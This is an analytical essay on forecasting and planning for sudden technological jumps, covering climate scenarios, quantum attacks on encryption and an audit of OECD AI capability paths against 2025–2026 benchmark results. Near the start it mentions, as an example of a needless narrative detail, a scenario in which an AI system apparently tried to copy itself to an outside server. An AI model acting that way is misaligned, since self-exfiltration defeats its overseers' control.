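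The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by giving the analysts a reason for it. Tversky and Kahneman found a similar effect when they asked how likely a flood in North America was to drown more than 1,000 people. The average estimate was 2.2% for such a flood anywhere on the continent and 3.1% for one caused by an earthquake in California.

This is awkward for anyone who writes a radical case, because they have to state what would cause the jump. A forecaster should keep the conditions that the jump requires and leave out consequences that are merely possible. The battery paragraph, for example, needs the durable film, because a reader can't check the limit without it, but it doesn't need the ferry company.

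The narrative for "Take-Off" contains many details that rapid progress in AI does not require. In it, for example, leading American companies have merged into a partnership with the government, and a leaked memo suggests that an AI system tried to copy itself to an outside server. Suppose a story adds five such details, each with an 80% chance if everything before it is true. The whole story is about a third as likely as rapid progress alone (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), yet some readers will find it more convincing.

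The office can reasonably argue that an employment ministry can't test its plans against a capability score of 5, because it needs to know what happens to jobs. The forecaster can meet that need by stating the jump in its own paragraph, then giving each ministry a separate list of possible consequences.

Asking for counts instead of percentages may also help. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group the higher figure, which is impossible because the second group is part of the first. When asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only about 25% made that mistake. An official could imagine 100 countries facing the same battery research and estimate in how many the better battery arrives, and in how many it arrives and the ferry company closes. None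 of these experiments tested scenarios labeled "not a prediction", so how much that label helps is unknown.

### How a high-end case became "business as usual"

Many people came to read RCP8.5, a radical case from climate science, as a forecast. It is a pathway for greenhouse gases that adds 8.5 watts of heating per square metre by 2100. Its designers meant it to represent the high end of futures without climate policy. The other three pathways in the original set had lower emissions and assumed some policy, so a researcher comparing a world with climate policy to one without could easily take RCP8.5 for the one without. Many papers and news reports called it "business as usual".

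In *Emissions – the "business as usual" story is misleading* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to treating RCP8.5 as a forecast. The scenario requires coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century, which would take more coal than is recoverable by some estimates. It leads to nearly 5°C of warming, while they estimated about 3°C under current policies. UK Climate Risk's *State of the Climate* cites a 2025 United Nations finding that current policies give a 66% chance of keeping warming below 2.8°C.

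Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the pathway in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). They found that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of the pathway, and that it was the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended heavily on land-use emissions, which are hard to measure, and that fossil-fuel emissions were already falling below the pathway.

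One can also defend using RCP8.5 while accepting that its emissions are unlikely. Arnell and colleagues use it for their storyline of stronger warming because its emissions are well above those expected under current policies. They point out that the world could also warm by more than 4°C if the climate proved very sensitive to greenhouse gases, or if thawing permafrost and dying forests released more carbon. The effect on the UK would be much the same in each case, so planners can use the results even if they doubt that the world will burn as much coal as RCP8.5 assumes.

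The critics are right that RCP8.5 should not be treated as the expected future, but this last defence is also valid because the scenario remains useful for testing plans. A study that reports flood damage under RCP8.5 is misleading if its first sentence presents the result as what will happen without new policies, but the same study can be sound if that sentence presents the result as a stress test.

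Clear labels may not stop readers from treating the extreme case as a forecast if it is also the easiest case to use. In the UK's 2018 climate projections, the global, regional and local sets of model results all assumed RCP8.5, a high-end emissions scenario. Lower emissions appeared only in a separate set of probabilistic projections. Anyone who wanted the detailed model results had to use the RCP8.5 ones as they were or rescale them, as Arnell and colleagues did to represent a world that warms by 4°C.

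Labels can also change as people pass them on. In July 2026, the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study modelling impact of sea-level rise* quoted the oceanographer Joanne Williams, who warned that a study of British coastal flooding needed careful presentation because it included high-end storylines. She described its storyline B as the "best plausible case" and storyline A as over-optimistic. *Quantifying UK coastal flood exposure under future sea-level rise to 2300*, a summary from the flood-modelling company Fathom, calls A the plausible best case and B the baseline. Neighbouring councils that read different accounts could plan for different sea levels. A name that includes the number and its purpose would be safer, such as "2.2 metres by 2100, for testing sea walls".

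The port's engineers can apply the same rule to the missile. If they publish a detailed map of what an 850-kilometre missile could hit, and mention the expected range of 620 kilometres only in a footnote, builders and insurers will use the map as a forecast. The engineers should print maps for both ranges on the same page and at the same scale, and label the 620-kilometre map "expected range" and the 850-kilometre map "for testing shelter plans".

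## Use the bound in a decision

A port that has mapped what an 850-kilometre missile could hit still has to decide what to build. Its engineers have given it a limit and their reasons for that limit, but no probability. The port can calculate how likely the missile would have to be for a precaution to be worth its cost, then check whether the evidence shows that the real chance is lower.

### The break-even probability

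Suppose sirens and an evacuation plan would cost the port 2 million dollars over ten years. If the missile arrives in that time, the port expects to lose 1 billion dollars, and the precaution would prevent 60% of the loss. The break-even probability $p^*$ is the chance at which the expected saving equals the cost:

$$p^* = \frac{C}{eL} = \frac{2\text{ million}}{0.6 \times 1\text{ billion}} \approx 0.33\%$$

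Here $C$ is the cost of the precaution, $L$ is the loss, and $e$ is the share of the loss that the precaution prevents. If the probability of the missile is above 0.33%, the sirens save more on average than they cost.

Based on the record of past technologies, the port's chance of being hit was about 1%. Satellite evidence lowered it only to 0.9%, because the satellites could hardly detect work on a lighter casing. Anyone who opposes the sirens therefore has to show that the chance is about 0.3% or less. The port's shelters are still a bad purchase, since they are worth their cost only if the chance is above 10%. The town at 1,000 kilometres would be hit only if the 900-kilometre bound were flawed (about 3%) and a large jump followed (about 1%). The combined chance is about 0.03%, so the town can do without sirens.

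The port can make its decision from a range of probabilities if the whole range lies above or below the break-even figure. If the figure falls inside the range, the port can look for a cheaper precaution or pay for research that would narrow the range.

The loss and the share prevented are estimates too. If the port would lose only 500 million and the sirens would prevent only 30% of that, the break-even probability rises to 1.3% and the sirens are no longer worth their cost. The formula also counts only average savings, so a port that a single attack would bankrupt may reasonably pay for protection even when the probability is below break-even.

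The port might prefer to wait for a warning and buy the sirens then. If a warning would come in time with probability $d$, and false alarms never occur, buying now is better only when the chance of the missile is above

$$\frac{C}{(1-d)\,eL + dC}$$

This figure is 3.2% if the chance of a timely warning is 90%, so the port should wait. The figure falls back to 0.33% if there is no chance of a timely warning.

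### How close quantum computers are to breaking encryption

In encryption, a warning would come too late for much of what needs protecting. Banks, hospitals and websites use public-key cryptography to agree on secret keys and to sign documents and software. One common method, RSA, is secure because no ordinary computer can find the two prime factors of a number with about 617 digits (2,048 bits). In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could. Such a computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. Shor's method also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative to RSA.

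The demonstrations so far are tiny. In 2001 an IBM team used seven qubits to factor 15, and in 2012 another group factored 21. Later claims to have factored larger numbers have mostly relied on choosing ones with a convenient structure or on methods that nobody expects to work at full size.

However, the size of the factored number is a poor metric because it could stay tiny until the machines are nearly good enough. Error rates are more informative. Physical qubits often make errors, so engineers spread the information of one "logical" qubit over many physical ones and correct errors as they appear. Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction* reports that Quantinuum's 98-qubit Helios machine stored information with about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds of checking, compared with 772 for Google's 105-qubit Willow chip.

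*Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that errors fell about twelvefold each time the team enlarged the logical qubit, from 7 physical qubits to 19 and then 37. Six more steps with the same reduction would bring errors below two in a trillion and use 271 physical qubits per logical qubit. A hundred such logical qubits would need about 27,000 physical qubits, close to Quantinuum's projection of 30,000.

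That projection assumes that the twelvefold gain continues. The record is also for storing information, not computing with it. On Helios, a simple operation between two logical qubits had about seven errors per 100,000 uses. One recent design for breaking RSA needs 6.5 billion operations, which would produce about 450,000 errors at that rate.

### How the target has moved

Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that breaking RSA would take 20 million qubits. They assumed a flat grid of superconducting qubits, each connected only to its neighbours, with one error per thousand operations. Craig Gidney kept these assumptions in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025), but allowed up to a week instead of eight hours. The new design cut the number of logical qubits from about 6,200 to 1,399, but raised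 the number of the most resource-intensive operations from about 2.6 billion to 6.5 billion.

Three estimates from 2026 are lower still, although they assume different hardware or different ways of correcting errors. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) lists one for the Pinnacle architecture. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) uses qubits designed to suppress one of the two main kinds of error. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) states its estimate in its title.

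| Estimate | Task | Physical qubits |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA, 2,048 bits | 20 million |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA, 2,048 bits | Under 1 million |
| Pinnacle, 2026 | RSA, 2,048 bits | 100,000 |
| Cat qubits, 2026 | RSA, 2,048 bits | 22,593 |
| Atomic qubits, 2026 | Shor's algorithm | 10,000 |

Only the first two rows are directly comparable. They show a twentyfold fall in six years, or a factor of about 1.65 a year. At that pace, the further tenfold fall to Pinnacle would have taken 4.6 years, but it took nine months, so it was a jump of almost four years. Two readings are too few to establish a trend, so this is not a robust jump.

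Quantum computers may break elliptic-curve cryptography first. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) calculates, under hardware assumptions similar to Gidney's, that fewer than half a million qubits could break the 256-bit curve that protects Bitcoin.

None of these reductions required a larger machine, so a new paper can suddenly bring the danger years closer. A planner who tracked only the hardware would have seen slow, steady growth while the requirement fell by a factor of twenty or more.

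### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, devised a simple test for when an organisation has to worry. Let $x$ be the number of years its data must stay secret, $y$ the years it needs to replace its encryption, and $z$ the years until a quantum computer can break the old kind. The organisation has a problem if

$$x + y > z$$

The last message under the old encryption goes out in year $y$ and must stay secret until year $x + y$. Someone who copied it can read it from year $z$ onward. The table uses two values of $z$.

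| Data | Years secret ($x$) | Years to migrate ($y$) | Machine in 4 years | Machine in 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 0 | 3 | Safe | Safe |
| Product designs | 5 | 3 | Exposed | Safe |
| Medical records | 25 | 10 | Exposed | Exposed |

Only the owner of the product designs benefits from a better forecast. The hospital is exposed unless the machine is at least 35 years away, so it can ignore most of the debate about when the machine will arrive. Even if the hospital replaced all its encryption tonight, a machine that arrived in nine years would expose any record that someone had already copied and that was still sensitive.

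In 2015 Mosca estimated a one in seven chance that a machine would break 2,048-bit RSA by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031. No such machine was publicly known at the end of 2026, which was the more likely outcome under his forecast. For the test, a cautious planner should base $z$ on the earliest date that nobody can rule out, rather than the date that seems most likely.

The migration term is long. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that past changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026). NIST published its first standards for the replacement, post-quantum cryptography, in August 2024, so a migration at that pace would end between 2034 and 2044.

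Governments have set faster schedules. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, requires federal agencies to protect key exchange in their most important systems by the end of 2030 and digital signatures by the end of 2031. It makes sense to protect key exchange first, because an attacker can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a capable quantum computer exists, but can't forge signatures until then.

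NIST's schedule for other systems is looser. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) lists the vulnerable methods and their replacements. NIST will discourage the old public-key methods after 2030 and forbid them under its standards after 2035. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* adds that approved symmetric encryption, where both sides already share a key, can mostly stay, so there is less to replace.

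Britain also aims to finish by 2035. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Cybersecurity Vendors Are Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era* reports that France's cybersecurity agency will stop approving products without quantum-safe encryption in 2027, and that Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare plan to finish migrating in 2029. None of these dates is a forecast of when the machine will arrive.

### Why the lack of a machine does not settle the matter

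Governments often pay for security after an attack. MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses* quotes Ari Schwartz, who manages cybersecurity services at the law firm Venable, as telling congressional staff, "If we do that in this case, we lose." Later upgrades cannot protect data that someone has already copied. For that data, the chance of a timely warning is close to zero, and the break-even probability stays at its lowest value.

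Suppose migrating early would cost the hospital 2 million dollars, and a leak of all its records would cost 1 billion. Attackers have already copied 40% of the records, so migration can prevent at most 60% of the loss. These numbers are the same as in the port example, so the hospital should migrate if the chance that a machine arrives while the records are still sensitive is above 0.33%.

Some physicists and mathematicians doubt that anyone will ever build the machine. The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov argued in 2018 that the state of a useful quantum computer would have more continuous variables than there are particles in the observable universe, and that nobody could control them all. The usual reply is that engineers control the qubits, not each variable of their joint state, and that reliable computing is possible in theory once errors are rare enough. The mathematician Gil Kalai has long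 argued that noise will make error correction fail as machines grow. The results from Willow and Helios, where larger codes had fewer errors, count against his view, though both machines are far smaller than needed.

Even strong doubts don't bring the probability below the hospital's break-even figure. If a planner is 95% sure that the machine is impossible, but gives it a 20% chance of arriving in time if it is possible, the overall chance is 1%, three times the break-even figure.

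The sceptics have a better case on costs and losses. Early machines would be scarce and slow. At 3.14 days per RSA key, the cat-qubit design could break about 116 keys a year, and its owner would probably start with governments and banks. The same design could break an elliptic-curve key in about an hour, or several thousand a year, but modern websites use a new key for each session. The expected loss for one hospital may therefore be far below 1 billion dollars. Migration could also cost more than 2 million dollars. If it cost 50 million and the savings were unchanged, it would pay for itself only at probabilities above 8.3%.

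New encryption also has risks. In 2022 researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a candidate for the new standards, in about an hour. In late 2026, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, Anthropic announced that its AI models had found a new theoretical attack on mathematical problems used for encryption. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* says that quantum computers could use the method even against post-quantum encryption. Anthropic said nobody could carry out the attack in practice. That week the US National Security Agency urged faster migration after AI companies disclosed other discoveries about encryption already in use. However, in a joint statement, it and two other agencies found no "immediate and widespread threat".

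The hospital can reduce this risk with hybrid encryption, which combines an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. In *Quantum computing's uncertain timetable*, Tim Hudson, president of the company behind the encryption software OpenSSL, describes it as attractive for organisations that don't want to rely on the new methods alone. Hybrid encryption takes more computing and adds complexity, but it removes most of the danger that migrating would leave the records less safe than before.

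### Stress tests and reverse stress tests

Banks already plan for severe events without agreeing on how likely they are. Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests large banks against a hypothetical recession that it says is not a forecast. In the 2024 test, unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by 36% and commercial property prices fell by 40%. The 31 banks tested would have lost about $685 billion in total. Their combined core capital, the money that absorbs losses, would have fallen from 12.7% to 9.9% of their risk-weighted assets, well above the 4.5% minimum. The size of the fall in each bank's capital ratio helps determine how much capital it must hold.

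The regulator tests whether a bank could survive a recession instead of estimating how likely the recession is. This still takes judgement, because someone has to choose how severe the recession is, and a harsher one makes banks hold more capital. For a technology, the bound can set how severe the test is. The hospital could test its plans against the machine arriving at the earliest date that nobody can rule out.

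A stress test covers only the dangers in its scenario. In the Federal Reserve's main scenarios for 2022 and 2023, interest rates fell close to zero. Silicon Valley Bank, which was not yet subject to the tests, failed in March 2023 after rates had risen and its bonds had lost value.

In a reverse stress test, an organization starts with a failure and works out what could cause it. British regulators require banks to identify the circumstances that would make their business unviable. The hospital would start with "strangers can read all our records" and list the possible causes: a quantum computer, a mathematical discovery, a stolen key, a faulty update, a careless supplier. Several have nothing to do with quantum computing, but knowing where it uses encryption and being able to replace that encryption quickly would help the hospital with most of them. The method is useful even for jumps that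 nobody has thought of, because the hospital can list the ways it could be harmed without listing every invention that might cause the harm.

### Triggers

Planners can delay some precautions until they observe an agreed trigger, at which point they must revise the bound or act on it. The Thames planners used water levels this way. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who assume artificial general intelligence is far off should revise that assumption if AI systems can, without help, complete software projects that take several weeks, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research.

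A trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the response. If a metric grows by a factor of $g$ a year and the response takes $T$ years, the trigger should be set at the dangerous level divided by $g^T$. Suppose the number of reliable logical qubits doubles every year, a machine needs 1,400 to break RSA, and the hospital needs five years to migrate. The trigger should be $1400/2^5$, or about 44 logical qubits. To allow for a sudden jump equal to three years of growth as well, the hospital would have to lower the trigger to $1400/2^8$, or about five, so it might as well begin migrating now.

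Triggers therefore work best if progress is roughly continuous, as Google DeepMind assumes in its safety plan. They offer little protection against a jump that goes past them. A fall in the number of qubits needed has the same effect as such a jump, so the hospital should state its trigger as a fraction of the current requirement.

Sarma and colleagues themselves warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, but no single one changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people dispute what it means when a system crosses one. Even the 50% figure is ambiguous, because AI companies might need more automation just to keep progress at its present pace, and most of the data is inside those companies.

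This is a good argument against automatic responses that are expensive or hard to undo, but it is weaker against small ones. For example, a government could commit to publishing a revised bound within 60 days of a trigger. This would stop officials from quietly moving the threshold, and it would not force them into a bad policy.

The right trigger also depends on what planners want to protect. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on the capabilities AI systems demonstrate before release. They would base help for workers on observed changes in jobs and wages. But legislatures need years to set up retraining and unemployment insurance, so they have to create these programs before the trigger is met and use them afterwards.

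### Does mere possibility justify anything?

If "not ruled out" is enough reason to spend money, a planner could defend almost any precaution. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out that opposite possibilities are just as easy to invent. One person may say that a new technology could lead to a disaster, and another that it could be the only way to prevent one. If neither has evidence, the two possibilities cancel out and give no reason to act either way. Hansson also suggests checking whether the same disaster could just as easily follow from the alternative.

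These checks eliminate many bad arguments. "Quantum computers might somehow cause a war" fails, because they might equally somehow prevent one. The threat to encryption passes, because Shor's method is mathematically proven, engineers have published designs for a machine to run it, and nobody has an equally detailed account of how leaving records under the old encryption would protect them from such a machine. The closest counterargument is that the new encryption might have a flaw. There is evidence for that possibility, and the hospital can respond by using a hybrid of the old and new encryption. Hansson's argument therefore applies to possibilities without a mechanism and does not refute the use of bounds in general.

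Enormous stakes create a harder problem for the break-even formula. The philosopher Nick Bostrom tells of an unarmed mugger who promises Pascal a fantastic reward tomorrow in return for his wallet today. However unlikely Pascal thinks the promise is, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a bargain. Similarly, if someone claims that a jump would cost $10^{18}$ dollars, a 2-million-dollar precaution that prevents 60% of the loss is worth buying once the jump's probability exceeds about three in a trillion. No evidence can show that the probability is lower than that, so the formula would approve every such precaution.

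One reply is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk such men do not fear. But the answer then depends on how finely the planner divides the risk. A hundred separate threats at one in 20,000 each would all fall below the cutoff, though together they amount to about 0.5%. A planner who uses a cutoff should apply it to the total risk that a precaution reduces.

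Another reply is to demand evidence for the size of the loss as well as for the jump. The hospital can estimate the cost of a leak from its number of patients and from past leaks, and that estimate can't reach $10^{18}$ dollars. This handles most practical cases, but not claims about human extinction, where the loss might be that large.

The planner also has to consider what else the money could buy. If ten precautions all pass the break-even test and the budget covers three, the planner still has to compare them. Sarma and colleagues warn that the argument from unequal costs, taken to extremes, "can justify almost any level of precautionary spending". They also point out that premature rules can favour large companies over new ones and discourage useful research, and that nobody can count the inventions never pursued.

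The break-even test is therefore most useful where evidence can distinguish a chance above the threshold from one below it. Base rates and engineering can do that at a threshold of 0.33%, but not at three in a trillion, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is far larger than the threshold. When the threshold is that low, a planner should not base the decision on the multiplication, and should favour precautions that would be worth having for other reasons.

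### Which precautions to take first

Cost, reversibility and usefulness in other scenarios suggest an order. The hospital could proceed like this:

1. **Do what pays even if the jump never comes.** The hospital should list where it uses encryption and how long each kind of data must stay secret. As Hudson notes, this also helps when a standard changes or someone finds an ordinary flaw. For governments facing uncertain AI progress, Sarma and colleagues put technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems in this group.
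2. **Keep later choices open while it is cheap.** Before buying a scanner that will run for fifteen years, the hospital should ask whether the manufacturer can update its encryption.
3. **Act now where waiting loses something for good.** Records that must stay secret for 25 years should move to hybrid encryption first, provided the chance of a machine is above the break-even figure.
4. **Attach a trigger to costly steps that can wait.** The hospital can replace systems that handle only short-lived data as they wear out, and speed this up if the number of reliable logical qubits passes the agreed level.
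5. **Leave until last whatever is expensive, permanent and useful in only one scenario.** Scrapping every old device this year would be an example. The hospital should do it only if the lowest defensible probability is above the break-even figure and no cheaper step would prevent most of the loss.

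## Check published bounds against events in AI, 2025 to 2026

A hospital that replaces its encryption because of a bound should later check whether the bound was any good. Checking whether events stayed within the numerical limit isn't enough. The missile engineers' bound of 900 kilometres also ruled out any new design entering service within two years. If the neighbour deploys a newly designed missile with a range of 700 kilometres after one year, the bound has failed, even though 700 is well below 900.

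An auditor can work through five steps:

1. Copy the metric, unit, starting value and date exactly as published.
2. Work out what the bound allowed on the day of the audit, as well as at its final date.
3. Find a reading of the same metric, with its error, and check that the test could have shown a value beyond the bound.
4. If events passed the bound, find the assumption that failed.
5. If they did not, ask whether the evidence available at publication would have justified a tighter bound.

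The fifth step should use only what people could have known at the time. If nobody has made a lighter casing work after ten years, the engineers may look timid for allowing 900 kilometres, but they had no grounds to exclude that figure when they wrote.

### The OECD's four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues did not discount any of the four scenarios in their OECD paper on AI in 2030, or give any of them a probability. They attached numbers to each scenario, so an auditor can check them, unlike the Government Office for Science's scenarios. According to the OECD, the work fed into the *International AI Safety Report*, so a mistake in the paper could spread. The paper came out on 3 February 2026 and uses evidence up to October 2025.

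The numbers are task lengths. For software, task length is the time a human expert would need for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. For driving, it is how long a car can go without human help.

| Scenario | Assumption about task length | Software, mid-2030 | Driving, mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | 10 hours |
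| Progress continues | Keeps doubling at the current rate | 24 days | 1 day |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% quicker | Over a month | 1 day |

A day here means 24 hours, so 24 days of software work is 576 hours, or more than 14 working weeks. Assuming eight-hour days would understate the figure by two-thirds.

The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted expected results in line with "slows" and "continues", but all of them thought a wide range was plausible.

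An auditor should not treat the fastest scenario as a limit. Hobbs and colleagues call its 10% figure "relatively arbitrary", and calculate that the same level of AI would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% quicker, or in 2034 if each came 3% quicker. But a ministry testing its plans against fast progress would probably have used this scenario, because the paper charts nothing faster.

### What the paths allowed by spring 2026

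The paper's annex starts software at 137 minutes, METR's result for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, and has it double every seven months. If progress continues, task length after $t$ months is

$$L(t) = 137 \times 2^{t/7} \text{ minutes}$$

By May 2026, nine months later, this gives about 5.6 hours. If progress accelerates, the first doubling takes seven months and the second 6.3, which gives 5.7 hours. Starting the clock in October 2025, when the paper's evidence ends, lowers both figures to 4.6 hours. (The annex's text puts GPT-5 at 217 minutes, apparently a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes. Even that start would give only about 9 hours.)

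On 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, with a reading of at least 16 hours, almost three times what the accelerating path allowed. However, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

An earlier model provides firmer evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Both OECD paths allowed less than 4.5 hours then, so even the low end of the interval is above them. The interval is wide because METR has few very long tasks and often had to guess how long a human would take on them.

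The size of the miss depends on the assumed doubling time. At seven months per doubling, growth from 137 minutes to 16 hours takes almost 20 months. It took nine, so Mythos Preview was about 11 months ahead of the OECD's path. But seven months was the long-run rate on METR's chart, and growth had since sped up. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. At that rate, Mythos Preview was only about two months early. The OECD's path failed mainly because it assumed growth that was too slow, and the 16-hour reading can be explained without a sudden jump.

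*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog analysis by Forecasting AI Futures, gives a higher estimate of 87 hours for Mythos Preview's task length. That would change the result, putting the model 28 months ahead of the OECD's path. The analysis reports that Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that Anthropic thought would take an expert more than 40 hours. Three tasks are too few to confirm the 87-hour estimate, and METR's test could not have confirmed it either. On either estimate, the model falls far short of the ten-year lead that AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump.

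Equal multiples of task length may also not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a human 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Progress from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The seven-month doubling time was estimated from data that include this easier range. Since GPT-5, doublings have come faster even though they have been harder on average.

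### Too narrow for 2026 and too wide for 2030

The accelerating path allowed for almost no surprise in its first year. It exceeded the continuing path by about seven minutes of work in May 2026, but by weeks in 2030. A jump could come at any time, so a bound should state what it allows in each year.

Hobbs and colleagues had evidence for a wider early bound in their annex. It showed AI systems' task length doubling every 2.5 months on science questions and every 2.9 months in mathematics. Without hindsight, they could have calculated what would happen if software matched the pace in science, the fastest field. Starting from August 2025, task length in software would have reached almost 28 hours by May 2026. A bound set there would have included METR's 16 hours, but not the blog's 87.

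For 2030, the paper's range for software runs from 4 hours to over a month, a factor of more than 180. Some of this width reflects conflicting evidence. Studies cited in the paper suggest that developers could keep scaling up training until 2030, but also that skills learned through training on mathematics and code might not carry over to other work. A planner can understand this disagreement and look for evidence to settle it. The top of the range has no such support because it rests on the arbitrary 10%.

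The bottom of the OECD's range was out of date before publication. Its figure for stalled progress in 2030 was 4 hours, but METR had already added Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, at about 5 hours. The margin of error on that estimate may have been large enough to include 4 hours, but the result for Opus 4.6 removed most of the doubt within weeks. Progress could still stall at a higher level, and Hobbs and colleagues mention a path on which AI advances rapidly until 2027 and then stops. But a ministry that planned for AI limited to 4-hour software tasks needs to raise that figure.

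The range for driving is much narrower, from 3 hours to 1 day, because task length there was doubling only every 20 months. A transport ministry may find this range easier to use, but it doesn't show that a jump in driving is less likely, because its fast end again extends an old trend.

### When the test runs out before the bound does

Cotra's forecast shows why an auditor has to check what a test can measure. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best task length at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of it being below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above 40. By March Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative. METR's reading for Mythos Preview then passed 15 hours with almost eight months left in the year.

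Cotra deserves credit for giving numbers that could turn out wrong. But METR could not reliably distinguish 24 hours from 40 with its tasks, so nobody could have used them to grade the upper half of the forecast. The OECD's figure of 24 days is 36 times the longest duration METR could measure reliably. Anyone who publishes such a bound should also say who will build a test long enough to check it.

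In November METR extended its test with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that the models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. An auditor who continued the old series with results from the new tasks would have to avoid mistaking a change in the tasks for a change in the models.

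### How the same year looks on different measures

The most dramatic change of 2026 came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. Humans can solve all of them. The best AI score recorded by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, rose from 0.5% when the test came out in March to 30.2% in July and 62.7% on 3 September.

Progress on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, barely changed pace. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), compares Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024 with 16.4 points a year since August 2025 in OpenAI's version of the index. At the higher rate, the best models would be only about two months ahead of Epoch's trend after a year.

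| Measure | Period | Change | Compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR task length | August 2025 to May 2026 | 2.3 to at least 16 hours | 2 to 11 months ahead |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March to September 2026 | 0.5% to 62.7% | No earlier trend |
| Epoch's index, OpenAI's version | Since August 2025 | 16.4 points a year | About 2 months ahead after a year |
| Epoch's index, Anthropic's version | October 2025 to October 2026 | 1.9 times the old rate | About 11 months ahead |
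| OpenAI's research tasks of 2 to 4 hours | March to October 2026 | 23% to 46% success | No earlier trend |

A steady rise in general ability can produce a sudden rise on a single test. Epoch's index builds on the method of Ho and colleagues, which assumes an S-shaped curve for each test:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the difficulty of the test, and $a$ is how sharply the score responds to capability. At 14 points a year, $C$ rises by about 6 points between March and September. If $a$ is 0.2, a score of 30% rises to about 60%. If $a$ is 0.94, a score of 0.5% rises to about 63%, as it did on ARC-AGI-3.

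The three ARC-AGI-3 scores fit a curve of this kind. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the score to its shortfall from 100% rose by about 1.1 a month from March to July and by about 1.0 a month from July to September, so there was no jump on that scale. But three readings from different models can't establish a trend, and developers may have improved their models on this kind of puzzle in particular. The data do not show how much of the rise came from such improvement.

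Scores also depend on the software used to run the model during the test. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing long sessions. If someone compared the March score with 99.9%, more than a third of the apparent progress would be due to the change of software.

Whether a jump on ARC-AGI-3 matters depends on the decision. Someone who runs a website that keeps out automated visitors with unfamiliar puzzles should pay attention to such a jump, because that defence could fail within months even if the combined index stays on trend. An official planning accountants' training needs a measure closer to accountants' work. The combined index is a better guide than a single set of puzzles, but results from real work would be better than either.

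### Real work and unreleased models

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's agents finish the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of 4 to 8 hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

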